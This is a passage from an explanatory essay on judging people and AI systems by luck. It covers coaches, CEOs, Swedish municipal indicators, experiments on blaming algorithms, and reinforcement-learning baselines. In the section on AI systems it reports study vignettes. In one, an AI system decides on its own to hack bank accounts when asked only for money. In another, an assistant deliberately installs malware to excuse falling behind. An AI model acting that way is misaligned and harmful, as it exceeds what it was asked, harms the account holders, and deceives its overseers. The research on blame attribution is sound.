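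Gay and colleagues suggest that these drawbacks may help explain why many companies do not follow the principle. A simpler rule that ignores bad luck may cause less resentment than a fair-minded adjustment that the manager considers too small. But the experiments measured intentions, and people who say they would leave a job may not do so. Clear measures of luck should also reduce the disagreement, since neither side can dispute the price of crude or the exchange rate, though they can still disagree about how much effect that price or rate had.

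### Schools and carbon emissions in Sweden

Chua and colleagues studied what happened when a large organisation adopted the principle. Since 2007, Swedish municipalities have used a voluntary system of about 40 indicators to compare the quality of services such as schools and elderly care. By 2017, almost 260 of the 290 municipalities were taking part. The researchers conducted 76 interviews in 2018 and 2019, observed 80 hours of meetings, and held follow-up interviews in 2023. The system rates whole municipalities and does not set anyone's pay, so the case is about which results an organisation should answer for.

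The system originally contained both "managing indicators", which a municipality could influence, and "information indicators", which it mostly could not. Many of the officials responsible for quality complained that poor results led to no action. In 2017 the system's managers therefore added a rule limiting the use of indicators that a municipality "cannot or can only modestly influence". They did this in the hope that teachers, care workers and politicians would act on results they could change, not out of concern for fairness.

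About 80 officials discussed the rule at a meeting in April 2018 and disagreed about it. The managers nevertheless replaced more than ten indicators that year, including those for residents' employment and health. They also changed the school results to cover only the pupils of schools a municipality ran, instead of every child living there. One manager pointed out that half of a municipality's children might attend private schools or schools elsewhere, over which it had no control. Critics replied that a municipality is responsible for the education of all its children. Some small municipalities do not run schools at every level, and would have no result for the levels they left to others.

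A year later the officials interpreted the rule more loosely. They argued that a municipality can influence more over a longer period, and that it can put pressure on the companies and other bodies it works with. A clear majority voted to report both versions of the school results. Later at the same meeting, they returned to the strict interpretation and rejected nearly every proposed indicator for the environment and society. One official said that two motorways crossing his municipality gave it a poor score for carbon dioxide emissions, and asked whether it should close them. In 2020 the managers added an indicator for food waste in the municipalities' own operations. By 2024 they had added only two more on sustainability, for organic food and fossil-free cars, and one manager later called such indicators "pretty boring".

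Some officials supported the new rule, including some who had first opposed it, because staff now recognised their own work in the results. But Chua and colleagues conclude that it left the system unable to measure performance on complex environmental and social problems, even though the system had been modernised partly for that purpose.

The damage came mainly from leaving measures out instead of adjusting them. A municipality could adjust its emissions figure, for example, by excluding motorway traffic or by comparing the figure with those of other municipalities that have motorways. Adjusting would have taken more work, since it required estimating the effect of each outside factor. The system's information indicators already offered an easier solution, because citizens could read them without using them to judge the staff.

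### A shock that a manager could have prepared for

At the 2019 meeting, one Swedish official said that a municipality cannot prevent a new law, but "we can control how we adapt to it". Many business losses are like this. A manager does not cause a strike, a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy, but she may be able to limit the damage, just as an oil executive can prepare for a change in the price of crude. The controllability principle requires head office to classify the loss as either controllable or uncontrollable, and either choice can be wrong.

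Suppose a division faces a 10% chance each year of a port strike that would cost it $5 million. For $200,000 a year, its manager can sign a contract with a second supplier that would reduce the loss from a strike to $1 million. The contract would save the company $400,000 a year on average, twice its cost. The manager's bonus is 1% of the division's profit.

| How head office treats the loss from a strike | Cost to her of a strike if she signed the contract | Cost to her if she did not | Does the contract pay for her? |
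|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | $0 | $0 | No |
| Counts all of it | $10,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Counts only what exceeds $1 million | $0 | $40,000 | Yes |

The contract reduces the manager's bonus by $2,000 a year. If head office treats the strike as uncontrollable and ignores the loss, she gains nothing in return, so she will not sign if she cares only about her bonus. If head office counts the whole loss, the contract saves her $4,000 a year on average and she will sign, but she still loses $10,000 in a strike that she prepared for as well as she could. Counting only the avoidable part of the loss gives her the same reason to sign without exposing her to that loss.

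To do this, head office has to know what the strike would have cost a division that had prepared. Other divisions' losses are a useful guide only if some of those divisions had prepared, because otherwise an unprepared manager's loss will look normal next to the average.

It can also take years for results to show which managers prepared. A manager who stays for five years has a 59% chance of never facing a strike, and until one happens, the manager who did not sign the contract reports $200,000 more profit each year. Head office can avoid this problem by checking each year whether each manager has a second supplier, but that works only for precautions somebody thought of in advance. If nobody at head office considered a second supplier before the strike, the manager's failure to find one is weak evidence of carelessness, although outcome bias will make it seem stronger after a $5 million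 loss.

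## Footballers, coaches and chief executives judged on chance results

When the price of crude rises, an executive's pay can rise too, even if nobody has misjudged her, because other companies offer her more money, her job gets bigger, and the shares she already owns gain value. This makes it hard to tell from pay alone whether anyone has misjudged luck. These other explanations are less likely to account for a football coach's choice of players or a club's decision to keep or dismiss its coach. In some of these cases chance alone decided the earlier result, and in others researchers can measure the luck separately from anything the agent did.

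### Shots that hit the post

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goalpost, because success and failure then differ only by chance. Whether the ball bounces into the net or back into play depends on a few centimetres that no player can control. Their data from European leagues include 13,066 such shots, of which 2,387 went in.

Simply comparing scorers with non-scorers would be unfair, because a ball may go in off the post more often from some positions than from others, and better players may reach those positions more often. Gauriot and Page explain in The Conversation that they therefore matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. They found no visible difference in skill or performance between the two groups of players.

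Coaches gave the players who had scored significantly more time on the pitch in the next match. Journalists rated them higher, and so did fans, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page was a professor. The scorers did not go on to play better, so the coaches were not responding to a confidence boost that improved their play.

This case fits Holmström's condition for a worthless signal almost exactly. Once a coach knows that a shot came from a certain spot and hit the post, a good player is no more likely than a poor one to have scored. The goal adds no information about the player, so the coach should ignore it when deciding whether he plays next week. Gauriot and Page describe their result as a violation of the informativeness principle.

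Playing time is better evidence than ratings that footballers are judged on luck. A journalist who gives a player a high mark may only be recording what he contributed to the match, including a lucky goal. A coach picks a team for future matches, and a lucky bounce off the post last week has no bearing on those. But the coach may know that the goal was lucky and still play the scorer because the crowd wants to see him.

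The effect was largest when the goal was critical to the outcome of the match, and for up-and-coming players rather than established ones. A bounce off the post carries no information about a player, so it should not change a coach's opinion of either group. The larger effect for up-and-coming players resembles sensible learning because a newcomer's first few matches should normally influence a coach more than one match by a player he has watched for five seasons. Newcomers gain or lose most from the mistake because the coach knows so little else about them.

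Coaches also seem to overreact to narrow results. *For What It's Worth* (Van Ours, 2025) cites a study of American professional basketball in which coaches were more likely to change their line-up after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was so small that it gave almost no information about how the team had played. Other researchers later found the same bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football.

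### Coaches and their opponents' injuries

Coaches are agents as well as principals, and a club's board can dismiss them mid-season. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied 149 such dismissals in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2016 and 2021. They measured luck by injuries to the opponents' key players, which make a team more likely to win but are outside its coach's influence. Injuries to his own players would be a worse measure, since hard training may cause some of them. Boards can find out about opponents' injuries because websites publish every player's injury history.

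The researchers counted a player as key if he started more than 90% of the matches he could have played in, which 829 of 4,636 players did. For each team, they added up the key players missing from its opponents' sides since the start of the season and subtracted the league median at the same stage. If a team's first three opponents were missing two, none and three key players, and the median team's opponents were missing three in total, the team's luck is 5 − 3 = +2. Teams with more of this luck won more points and stood higher in the table, so it affects the results boards look at.

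Clubs dismissed their coach after about 1% of matches. Jedelhauser and colleagues found that this probability was 0.28 percentage points (28%) lower when luck was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 missing players). This estimate compares matches within the same team and season and controls for the share of matches the team had won. Without any of these controls, the reduction is 22%.

Among coaches with the same share of wins, boards were less likely to dismiss those who had faced weakened opponents. A board that filtered out luck would be more likely to dismiss them, because if two coaches have each won 40% of their matches, the one who faced weakened opponents has done worse. However, the measure of wins counts draws as losses and ignores the margin of defeat, so luck may have influenced the boards through draws and narrower defeats.

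When the researchers separated good luck from bad, only bad luck affected dismissals, and the estimated effect of good luck was almost exactly zero. Each missing player below the median raised the chance of dismissal by 0.44 percentage points per match. A standard deviation of bad luck (0.83 players) therefore raised it by about 36% of the average. Jedelhauser and colleagues put the increase at 52%, but their reported effect and standard deviation give 36%.

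Bad luck hurt coaches most when their teams were already in trouble. The table shows how much the chance of dismissal after a match rose for each missing player fewer than the median, calculated from estimates by Jedelhauser and colleagues.

| Team's position in the league | Increase in the chance of dismissal |
|---|---|
| Same place as at the end of last season | 0.5 points |
| Five places lower than at the end of last season | 1.3 points |
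| Outside the relegation places | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| In the relegation places | 2.3 points |

Teams in the relegation places drop to a lower league if they finish there, which costs them a lot of money.

The finding that good luck goes unrewarded is less certain. The estimate is imprecise, and good luck could plausibly reduce the chance of dismissal by about half as much as bad luck raises it. A coach whose team is doing well is in little danger of dismissal, so good luck can hardly make his job any safer. His club may reward him with a longer contract or more money, which the study does not measure. The researchers point out that dismissal is a better measure of punishment than of reward. Executives' pay is a better measure of reward than of punishment, so the two kinds of evidence may differ on how strongly good luck is rewarded compared with how strongly bad luck is punished.

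### Dismissal as a gamble

Jedelhauser and colleagues think boards under pressure are distracted, and so give results more weight than they deserve. But a board may also have a good reason to dismiss a coach it knows was only unlucky. Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, sets out a simple model of this. A new coach's ability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. The club earns nothing if its coach's ability is below some threshold, and otherwise earns an amount equal to his ability.

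Suppose that a club earns nothing unless its coach's ability exceeds a threshold of 0.6, and the present coach's ability is 0.55. A new coach will probably be worse, but he has a 40% chance of clearing the threshold, so hiring him earns the club 0.32 on average. Bad luck early in the season can put a club in this position, because it then needs better results from the remaining matches to avoid relegation. Its board can dismiss the coach because of that bad luck without thinking any less of him, so the dismissal is not evidence of outcome bias.

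The model fits the large effect among teams facing relegation. It does not explain why bad luck also put coaches at risk when their teams were in exactly the same position as they had finished the season before. It also assumes that replacing a coach costs nothing, although a club often has to pay the old coach until his contract ends.

Replacing a coach does not seem to improve results on average, because a bad run usually ends whether or not the coach leaves. In the five big leagues, van Ours found that clubs won between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match after replacing a coach who had been getting poor results. When they made the change, the clubs had about four or five fewer points than bookmakers' odds had implied for the season so far. The gap was about the same at the end of the season, so under the new coach they did roughly as well as the bookmakers expected. In the Dutch league,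 van Ours compared seasons in which a club changed coach with seasons in which the same club did equally badly but kept its coach. Results improved by a similar amount in both.

Earlier work by two of Jedelhauser's colleagues found that dismissing a coach improved results only if the team had really been playing badly, not if it had just been unlucky. If that is right, clubs that fail to filter out luck bear the cost of dismissals that don't help.

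### Chief executives in a bad year for the industry

Company boards also dismiss chief executives after bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, collected 3,365 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009 and identified those the board had forced. They split each company's share return into the part its industry's return predicted and the remainder, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan had used the price of crude oil. If boards filter out luck, only the remainder should affect dismissals.

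When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, boards became twice as likely to dismiss their chief executives. A bad year for the whole stock market had a similar but smaller effect.

*Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2014) includes tests that can be used to estimate how much luck boards filter out when they dismiss chief executives. In one version, a fall of 10 percentage points in the company's own part of the return raised the rate of dismissal by about 29%, and an equal fall caused by the industry raised it by about 17%. Across the four versions, the industry's part had between half and two-thirds of the effect of the company's own, so boards seem to have removed between a third and a half of the luck. With accounting returns instead of share returns, the two parts had almost the same effect, though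 the estimate for the industry was much less precise.

Jenter and Kanaan repeated the test with companies worth less than 1% of their industry, because a large company can influence its industry's average. The industry's part still had about half the effect of the company's own. Fear of price wars cannot explain this, since a small company's chief executive could do little harm to the industry by competing harder.

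Skimming is an even less likely explanation. An executive with power over her board might get it to pay her for good luck but would hardly get it to dismiss her for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan found no consistent sign that boards filtered out luck more or less when the executive was a founder, had a large shareholding or was unusually highly paid, or when the board was full of insiders.

Jenter and Kanaan measured how share prices reacted to 791 forced departures of executives. In 132 of them, the company had beaten its industry's return over the previous year. Boards clearly considered more than a single year's return relative to the industry, and may have dismissed these executives for other reasons, such as a scandal or a quarrel over strategy.

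### Experiments in which the judge can see the luck

Outside a laboratory, nobody can be sure what a principal knew. A football board may not have counted the injuries, and a company's directors may have believed a better executive would have foreseen the slump. In an experiment, researchers can tell the principal everything and see whether luck still affects the judgement.

In a 2013 study by Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, agents chose between a safe option and a lottery. According to Jedelhauser and colleagues, principals punished the agents based on the lottery's outcome, which the agents could not control. An agent who chose a good lottery and lost had made the same decision as one who chose it and won.

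In a 2019 experiment by Brownback and Kuhn, principals could see both the agent's effort and the luck, so the result gave them no new information. They punished unlucky agents anyway. The researchers traced this to a mistaken belief that lucky agents work harder than unlucky ones. Independent judges with no stake in the result showed the same bias, so anger over lost money cannot be the whole explanation, although it may add to the effect when the principal does lose money.

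These results agree with Baron and Hershey's work on medical choices and its 2023 replication. In Hong and Henrich's experiments (*Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, 2026), people attributed success and failure too much to skill and effort when chance had played a large part.

The results of these experiments differ on whether good or bad luck has the stronger effect. Jedelhauser and colleagues cite one in which people received more blame for bad outcomes than credit for good ones, and another, with financial agents, in which the bias was stronger after good outcomes. In the second, principals knew the odds of each investment, and they rewarded a successful one even if they had disagreed with it beforehand.

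### When results are fair evidence

Judging by results is often sensible, as Gauriot and Page themselves point out, because effort and skill are usually hard to see.

Suppose a board thinks its coach is equally likely to be good or poor. A good coach wins 50% of his matches and a poor one wins 30%. If the team wins only three of its first ten matches, the probability that the coach is good falls from 50% to 31%. The board is right to think less of him, even though luck affected the results, because a poor coach is more likely than a good one to win only three.

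Now suppose the board also knows that the opponents were unusually strong in all ten matches, so that a good coach would win 40% of them and a poor one 20%. Three wins are then about as likely under either coach, and the probability that he is good is 52%. A board that ignores the strength of the opponents will still estimate that probability at 31%.

The argument that results carry information doesn't justify judging footballers on shots that hit the post, because chance alone determines which of those shots go in. It also doesn't justify judging by results in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, because the principals had already seen the effort they were trying to judge.

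The case for judging people on chance results is strongest for chief executives. A slump may change which skills a company needs, so an executive who suited a period of growth may be wrong for a period of cuts. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) presents a model in which it can be efficient for dismissals to depend on the industry's performance as well as the company's own. The company then replaces the executive to meet its future needs rather than to punish past results. Dismissing a football coach over results that depended on opponents' injuries is harder to defend in this way, since the injuries do not change what a club needs from its coach unless the results push it towards relegation.

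Boards might also learn more about an executive in a slump than in a boom. If so, slumps should matter most for new executives, about whom boards know least, but Jenter and Kanaan found no such difference between executives with short and long tenures. They also found that share prices reacted similarly to dismissals in good and bad years for the industry. When the dismissed executive had done worse than rivals, share prices fell by an average of 1.6% over three days in bad years and 1.9% in good ones. This does not support the view that investors see dismissals in a slump as mistakes, but share prices are an imprecise test because the announcement of a dismissal also reveals other bad news.

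*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (2021) offers some support for the boards. It estimates that between 38% and 55% of all chief executive departures would not have happened if performance had been good, well above the share that companies visibly forced. Boards seem to learn slowly about ability, and to act as if an executive's ability, or her fit with the company, often changes. If fit does change often, recent results are more informative than they would otherwise be. That is a reason to watch the company's own results closely, but it justifies counting the industry's results only if industry slumps change the fit.

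### Whether expected goals have helped

Football now has a measure, expected goals, that filters out much of the luck. It estimates the probability that an average player would score from each shot, based on factors such as distance, angle and type of attack. Two shots from the same spot that hit the post have about the same value, even if one bounces in and the other bounces out. Recent expected goals also predict a team's future results better than recent goals do.

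The measure shows how misleading a few matches can be. Suppose a team creates chances worth 1.8 goals and its opponent creates chances worth 0.9. If goals follow the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for rare events, the team will win 59% of such matches, draw 23% and lose 18%. With three points for a win and one for a draw, it will average about six points over three such matches. About 6% of the time, though, it will get two points or fewer, and its coach will look as if he is failing.

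In *Managing randomness*, Brechot and Flepp (2018) proposed using expected goals to evaluate teams and observed that clubs often relied heavily on recent results. Van Ours tested whether this was still true in the five big leagues from 2017 to 2025, when expected goals were available. He compared how coach changes responded to the points won in the last three matches and to the points that expected goals implied. Actual points had a significant effect in all five leagues, and expected points only in Germany.

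In his figures, 223 of the 264 coaches whom clubs replaced had won no more points in their last three matches than expected goals implied. If clubs judged coaches only on how well their teams had played, we would expect a little over half to be in that group.

This evidence has weaknesses. In France and Germany the estimate for expected points was at least as large as the one for actual points, and in France it was insignificant only because it was imprecise. Expected goals also don't account for who takes the shots. A team with poor finishers will keep scoring fewer goals than expected, and its coach may be partly responsible if he chose them. Some of the gap between results and expected goals is therefore information about the coach, and a club can reasonably take it into account.

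Dutch clubs seem somewhat less swayed by luck. Van Ours found that, over seven seasons, results and expected goals mattered equally in clubs' decisions to change coach. The study covers only 31 changes, so it cannot measure either effect precisely, and clubs that gave results any weight beyond what they reveal about the coach would still be blaming or rewarding coaches for luck. Neither study can show whether the bias has shrunk, because researchers have no expected-goals data for earlier seasons.

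Better measures may not change decisions if the principal has to satisfy people who don't use them. Van Ours suggests that a club's management may benefit from ignoring expected goals, because its stakeholders do not agree on using them to judge past performance. Supporters and sponsors see the league table, so a board that keeps an unlucky coach has to defend that decision to them after every further defeat.

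## People judging decisions made by algorithms

A football board that overlooks luck can misjudge only the coach, because he chooses the team himself. When an algorithm takes part in a decision, people can also credit or blame the algorithm, the person who chose to use it, or the company that built it. Several recent experiments examine how people divide credit and blame in these cases. Most ask participants to judge the humans involved, and only a few separate luck from conduct.

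### Judging the person who uses the algorithm

In Ismagilova and Ploner's *Ain't blaming you* (2025), a principal hands a risky investment decision to an agent, who can make it himself or leave it to an algorithm. The principal then rewards or penalizes the agent, sometimes before learning how the investment turned out and sometimes after. If the principal decides before learning the result, luck cannot affect the reward or penalty, so comparing the two cases shows how much knowing the result changes the principal's judgement.

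In one experiment, results heavily influenced how principals judged an agent's decision, whether he had made it himself or used an algorithm. The principals judged only the human agent, not the algorithm. The experiment is therefore evidence that people who use algorithms still gain and lose from luck, but it does not show whether people credit or blame the algorithm itself.

The agents took as much risk and relied on the algorithm as often whether the principal set the reward before or after the result. They did so even though an agent who expects the principal to judge him by results has a reason to choose safer investments or to use the algorithm as an excuse.

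Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, let chance help decide the result. Each of 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count towards another participant's bonus. The substitute was another person for 76 participants and, for the other 73, an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. A random draw then picked one of the ten answers, and the other participant got the bonus only if it was right.

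The person who stood to receive the bonus could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. Before learning what had happened, they named an amount for each possible case. The table shows the average amounts they added.

| Group | Whose answers counted | Right answer drawn | Wrong answer drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute was a person | Chooser's own | €2.03 | €0.73 |
| Substitute was a person | Another person's | €2.09 | €0.83 |
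| Substitute was an algorithm | Chooser's own | €2.38 | €0.85 |
| Substitute was an algorithm | Algorithm's | €2.70 | €1.30 |

The last row is the closest to a pure test of luck. Everyone in that group had seen the algorithm's record, so once they knew the chooser had relied on it, the draw added no information about the chooser. They still paid more than twice as much after a right answer as after a wrong one. Part of the gap may be gratitude, though, because a right answer also earned them a bonus they could share.

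Feier and colleagues found that, after a failure, people who had used the algorithm received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. People who had used a human substitute received 10 cents more, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

The evidence that using a machine brought a larger benefit than using a person is thin. The difference was about 35 cents, but the reported test results imply a standard error of about 27 cents, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants did not seem to count on the leniency either. In the algorithm group, 56% handed over the task, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

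*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) found that borrowers in a lending game were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and less likely still when she had delegated it to an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. People may excuse a delegator for a machine's mistake and still resent her for not making the decision herself.

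*Artificial fairness?*, a study of trust in police decisions, compared a human decision maker with an algorithm and a successful result with an unsuccessful one. Participants considered a decision less biased when it had turned out well, whether or not the algorithm was involved. The gap was modest, a little under 0.3 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistic. A good result may be evidence that the police judged accurately, but it is weak evidence that they were unbiased.

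### Two AI advisers and a late result

Judging gets harder when several AI systems contribute and the result comes only at the end. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines this situation in a game where players commanded one side of a naval battle. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how to divide five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI system recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Each player played six games and saw the final score at the end of each. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them.

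Players changed their tactics more after losing than after winning, mainly when they had been taking risks. They became more cautious after a heavy defeat (a score of −4 or worse) than after a clear win (+4 or better). The difference was not significant when the cutoffs were −1 and +1.

The changes players made often did not address the cause of the defeat. Players scored best when they sent out defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser's approach was to send them immediately and all together. The timing of attacks mattered much less. Yet after bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same approach to defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, a problem that also arises in training AI systems.

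That conclusion is inferred from the players' tactics. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. If so, the players correctly identified defence as the problem but chose a poor remedy. After each game, the researchers asked players whether either adviser had made a completely wrong suggestion. The answers would help to settle the matter, but the researchers have not analysed them.

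The 26 players produced only 130 pairs of consecutive games, and the five pairs from each player are not independent. Some comparisons rest on a few switches. The games were also ordered so that an easier one always followed a hard one and a harder one always followed an easy one. Since bad scores were most common in hard games, some of the changes after a defeat may be responses to a weaker opponent.

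The difficulty of each game is observable luck, because players could see the enemy's aircraft and did not choose them. By design, the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games and fully trained in the others, so the worst advice came with the best scores. Players who did not account for difficulty would trust the poor advisers more than the good ones. Players rated their trust in each adviser on a five-point scale after every game. Those ratings have also not yet been analysed, but they could show whether people credit an AI system for an easy opponent.

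### User, AI system and developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people divide responsibility when an AI system does something harmful. Each study had between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In every story they judged, somebody hacks into hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. The stories differ in who sets the goal and who chooses the method. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

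| Story | Blame for AI system | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI system to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI system decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI system tells a human to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| AI system asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

Participants mostly blamed the party that decided to hack. But when one party gave the order and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI system that follows orders has little freedom to refuse, whereas a human could have said no. Giving the AI system more autonomy did not always increase its share of the blame, since participants blamed it about as much for choosing its own goal as for choosing only the method.

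In another study, the story included the developer, who had either ignored a safety test that revealed the danger or never run one. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, about equal to both the user who ordered the hacking and the AI system that chose it. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI system's.

The user's blame rating also depended on how the researchers described the machine. In the story where the user only asks for money, the rating was 50 when they described the AI system as a single thing, and 28 when they split it into a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing in both versions. Different people took part in the two studies, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an investigator who lists more of a system's components may unintentionally make its user look less responsible.

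All of these stories end with the same loss, so they show whom people blame when something goes wrong, but not whether people would blame the same conduct less if the bank's defences had held by luck. Carro and Lagnado also point out that a user might ask an AI system to break into a bank as part of a security test, and that mentioning this in the story could change how people divide the blame.

### One system's bad act and the reputation of others

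With relative performance evaluation, a rival's bad result helps the agent because it suggests that conditions were hard for everyone. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, found the reverse with AI systems. Participants read about an assistant at work that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave immorally.

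In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the bad act damaged the reputation of the whole group whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans. An AI's bad act raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.5 to 3.6, while a human's bad act barely changed the rating for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues think people see AIs as much alike but know how much humans differ. They did not test this explanation.

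Whether the reaction is a mistake depends on what the systems share. Suppose an evaluator thinks each system is equally likely to be sound or flawed. When a test is working, a sound system fails it 10% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. There is a 20% chance that the test is broken, in which case every system fails. If one system fails, the probability that it is flawed rises to 68%. If an unrelated system then fails the same test, the probability that the first is flawed falls to 59%, because the test is now more likely to be broken.

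Now suppose the test is known to work and two systems come from the same training process, so either both are sound or both are flawed. If one system fails, the probability of a flaw rises to 83%, and if the other also fails, it rises to 96%. The second system's failure is an excuse for the first when the same luck affects both, but it is further evidence against the first when they share any defect.

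In the story, the assistant chose to do harm, so there was no shared luck to filter out. Thinking less of similar systems is therefore reasonable to some extent, but thinking less of all AIs is harder to justify. The experiment does not test how people judge several systems that fail for a reason outside their control. But an evaluator who generalised in the same way would count a shared failure against each system, when it should count in their favour.

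### Rating the AI system itself

Two studies come closer to testing whether people filter luck out of their opinion of an AI system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched image sequences in which an AI system had to mark every person near a railway track. A person's visibility affects the system's result, and participants could see it for themselves, so it is observable luck.

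Participants lowered their ratings by about 30 points when the system missed people who were barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed people who were easy to see. Poor visibility reduced the penalty by a little over a quarter. When the system succeeded, participants rated it no higher for finding people who were hard to see than for finding people who were easy to see, and no higher for finding fifteen people than for finding one.

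Even the small allowance for difficulty may have another cause. People who are hard to see are often far away, so missing them is less dangerous because the train might still have time to brake. But participants who thought the question was about safety in use had good reason to penalize the system heavily, since a railway needs to know how often it misses people, whatever the reason.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied whether a risky decision caused harm and whether a human, a corporation or an AI system made it. For the AI system, they found the opposite of outcome bias. Their 513 participants blamed it less, and thought it had known less about the risk, when its decision caused harm than when nobody was hurt.

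Stuart and Kneer's preferred hypothesis is that people want somebody to answer for real harm, and an AI system cannot do so in the way a person can. People may then look for a human to blame, such as the system's creator. Carro and Lagnado's results fit this only in part, since their participants held the developer responsible but did not blame the AI system any less as a result.

No known study has asked professional evaluators to rate an AI system's alignment while varying only luck. The experiments described here are only a limited substitute. They make it likely that people still judge a decision by its results when an algorithm is involved. They don't show whether people judge the AI system itself too harshly or too leniently, because participants penalized the train system for failures that were hard to avoid but excused Stuart and Kneer's system for harm.

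The two results could both be right, since one study measured ratings of performance and the other measured blame. A person may think that a machine does not deserve blame and still stop trusting it. A judgement of alignment resembles both measures, because it covers a system's aims as well as its conduct. Most participants were members of the public or students reacting to a short story or a game, whereas an evaluator can study records of what the system did and run the test again. Expertise may not be enough to stop evaluators from judging a system by its luck, since company directors are experienced, have access to the relevant figures and still pay executives for luck.

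A direct test would give evaluators records of an AI system's conduct that were identical except for something the system did not cause, such as whether a computer it broke into happened to hold real customer data. If each evaluator saw one version and the effect were as large as in the police study, the researchers would need about 200 evaluators per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many professionals would be difficult. Showing everyone both versions would take far fewer people, but it would also make the irrelevant difference obvious, so evaluators could correct for it. Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even with that design. The replication in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* showed each participant only one outcome.

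## Reinforcement learning: subtracting a baseline from the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by reward. The system tries something, and a training program scores the result, then adjusts the system to make what it did more likely after a high score and less likely after a low one. Developers use this method for systems that play games and for language models that solve math problems. The developer sets the reward, so she is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The scores she sees, like the results a company's board sees, depend partly on luck.

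Reinforcement learning researchers routinely subtract some of the luck from a system's reward. They call the amount they subtract a baseline, and a short proof shows which baselines are safe to use.

### The update rule and the proof

A system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The oldest policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, changes the parameters after each attempt in proportion to

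(R − b)·∇log π(a)

Here R is the reward, b is the baseline, and π(a) is the probability the system gave to the action it took. The term ∇log π(a) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Without a baseline, the average of many such updates points in the direction that raises the average reward. Subtracting b leaves that average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action:

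average of b·∇log π(a) = b·Σ π(a)·∇π(a)/π(a) = b·Σ ∇π(a)

b·Σ ∇π(a) = b·∇Σ π(a) = b·∇1 = 0

The first line holds because the slope of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's slope divided by the quantity. The second holds because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. The baseline can be random, since the proof works for each value it can take.

### A worked example

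Suppose a system is currently equally likely to choose action A, which has a reward of 1, and action B, which has a reward of 0. Whichever it chooses, a shock then adds 10 to the reward or subtracts 10, with equal probability. The system has one parameter, and raising it makes A more likely. With the usual logistic formula for probabilities, ∇log π(a) is 0.5 after A and −0.5 after B. The table shows the update in each of the four equally likely cases.

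| Action | Shock | Reward | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 0.5 | Update with a baseline of 0.5 plus the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 11 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| A | −10 | −9 | −4.5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| B | +10 | 10 | −5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| B | −10 | −10 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | | 100.25 | 25.06 | 25 | 0 |

The average update is 0.25 in every column, so all three methods eventually teach the system to prefer A. But in the first two columns, half of the updates push the system toward B, because a bad shock counts against A or a good one counts in favor of B. A constant baseline equal to the average reward hardly helps, since it is the same after good and bad shocks.

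The developer can solve the problem by averaging over many attempts. Individual updates have a standard deviation of about 5, so she needs about 1,600 attempts before the average update of 0.25 is two standard errors from zero, compared with one attempt if the baseline includes the shock.

These extra attempts correspond to the executive's risk premium in the optimal pay rule. When luck affects an AI system's reward, the developer has to use more computing time rather than offer higher pay.

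### Baselines that use hindsight

The usual baseline is the average reward the system can expect from its present situation. Subtracting it removes luck that was visible before the action, such as an easy starting position, but not a shock that arrives later. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) proposes baselines that also use information that became known after the action.

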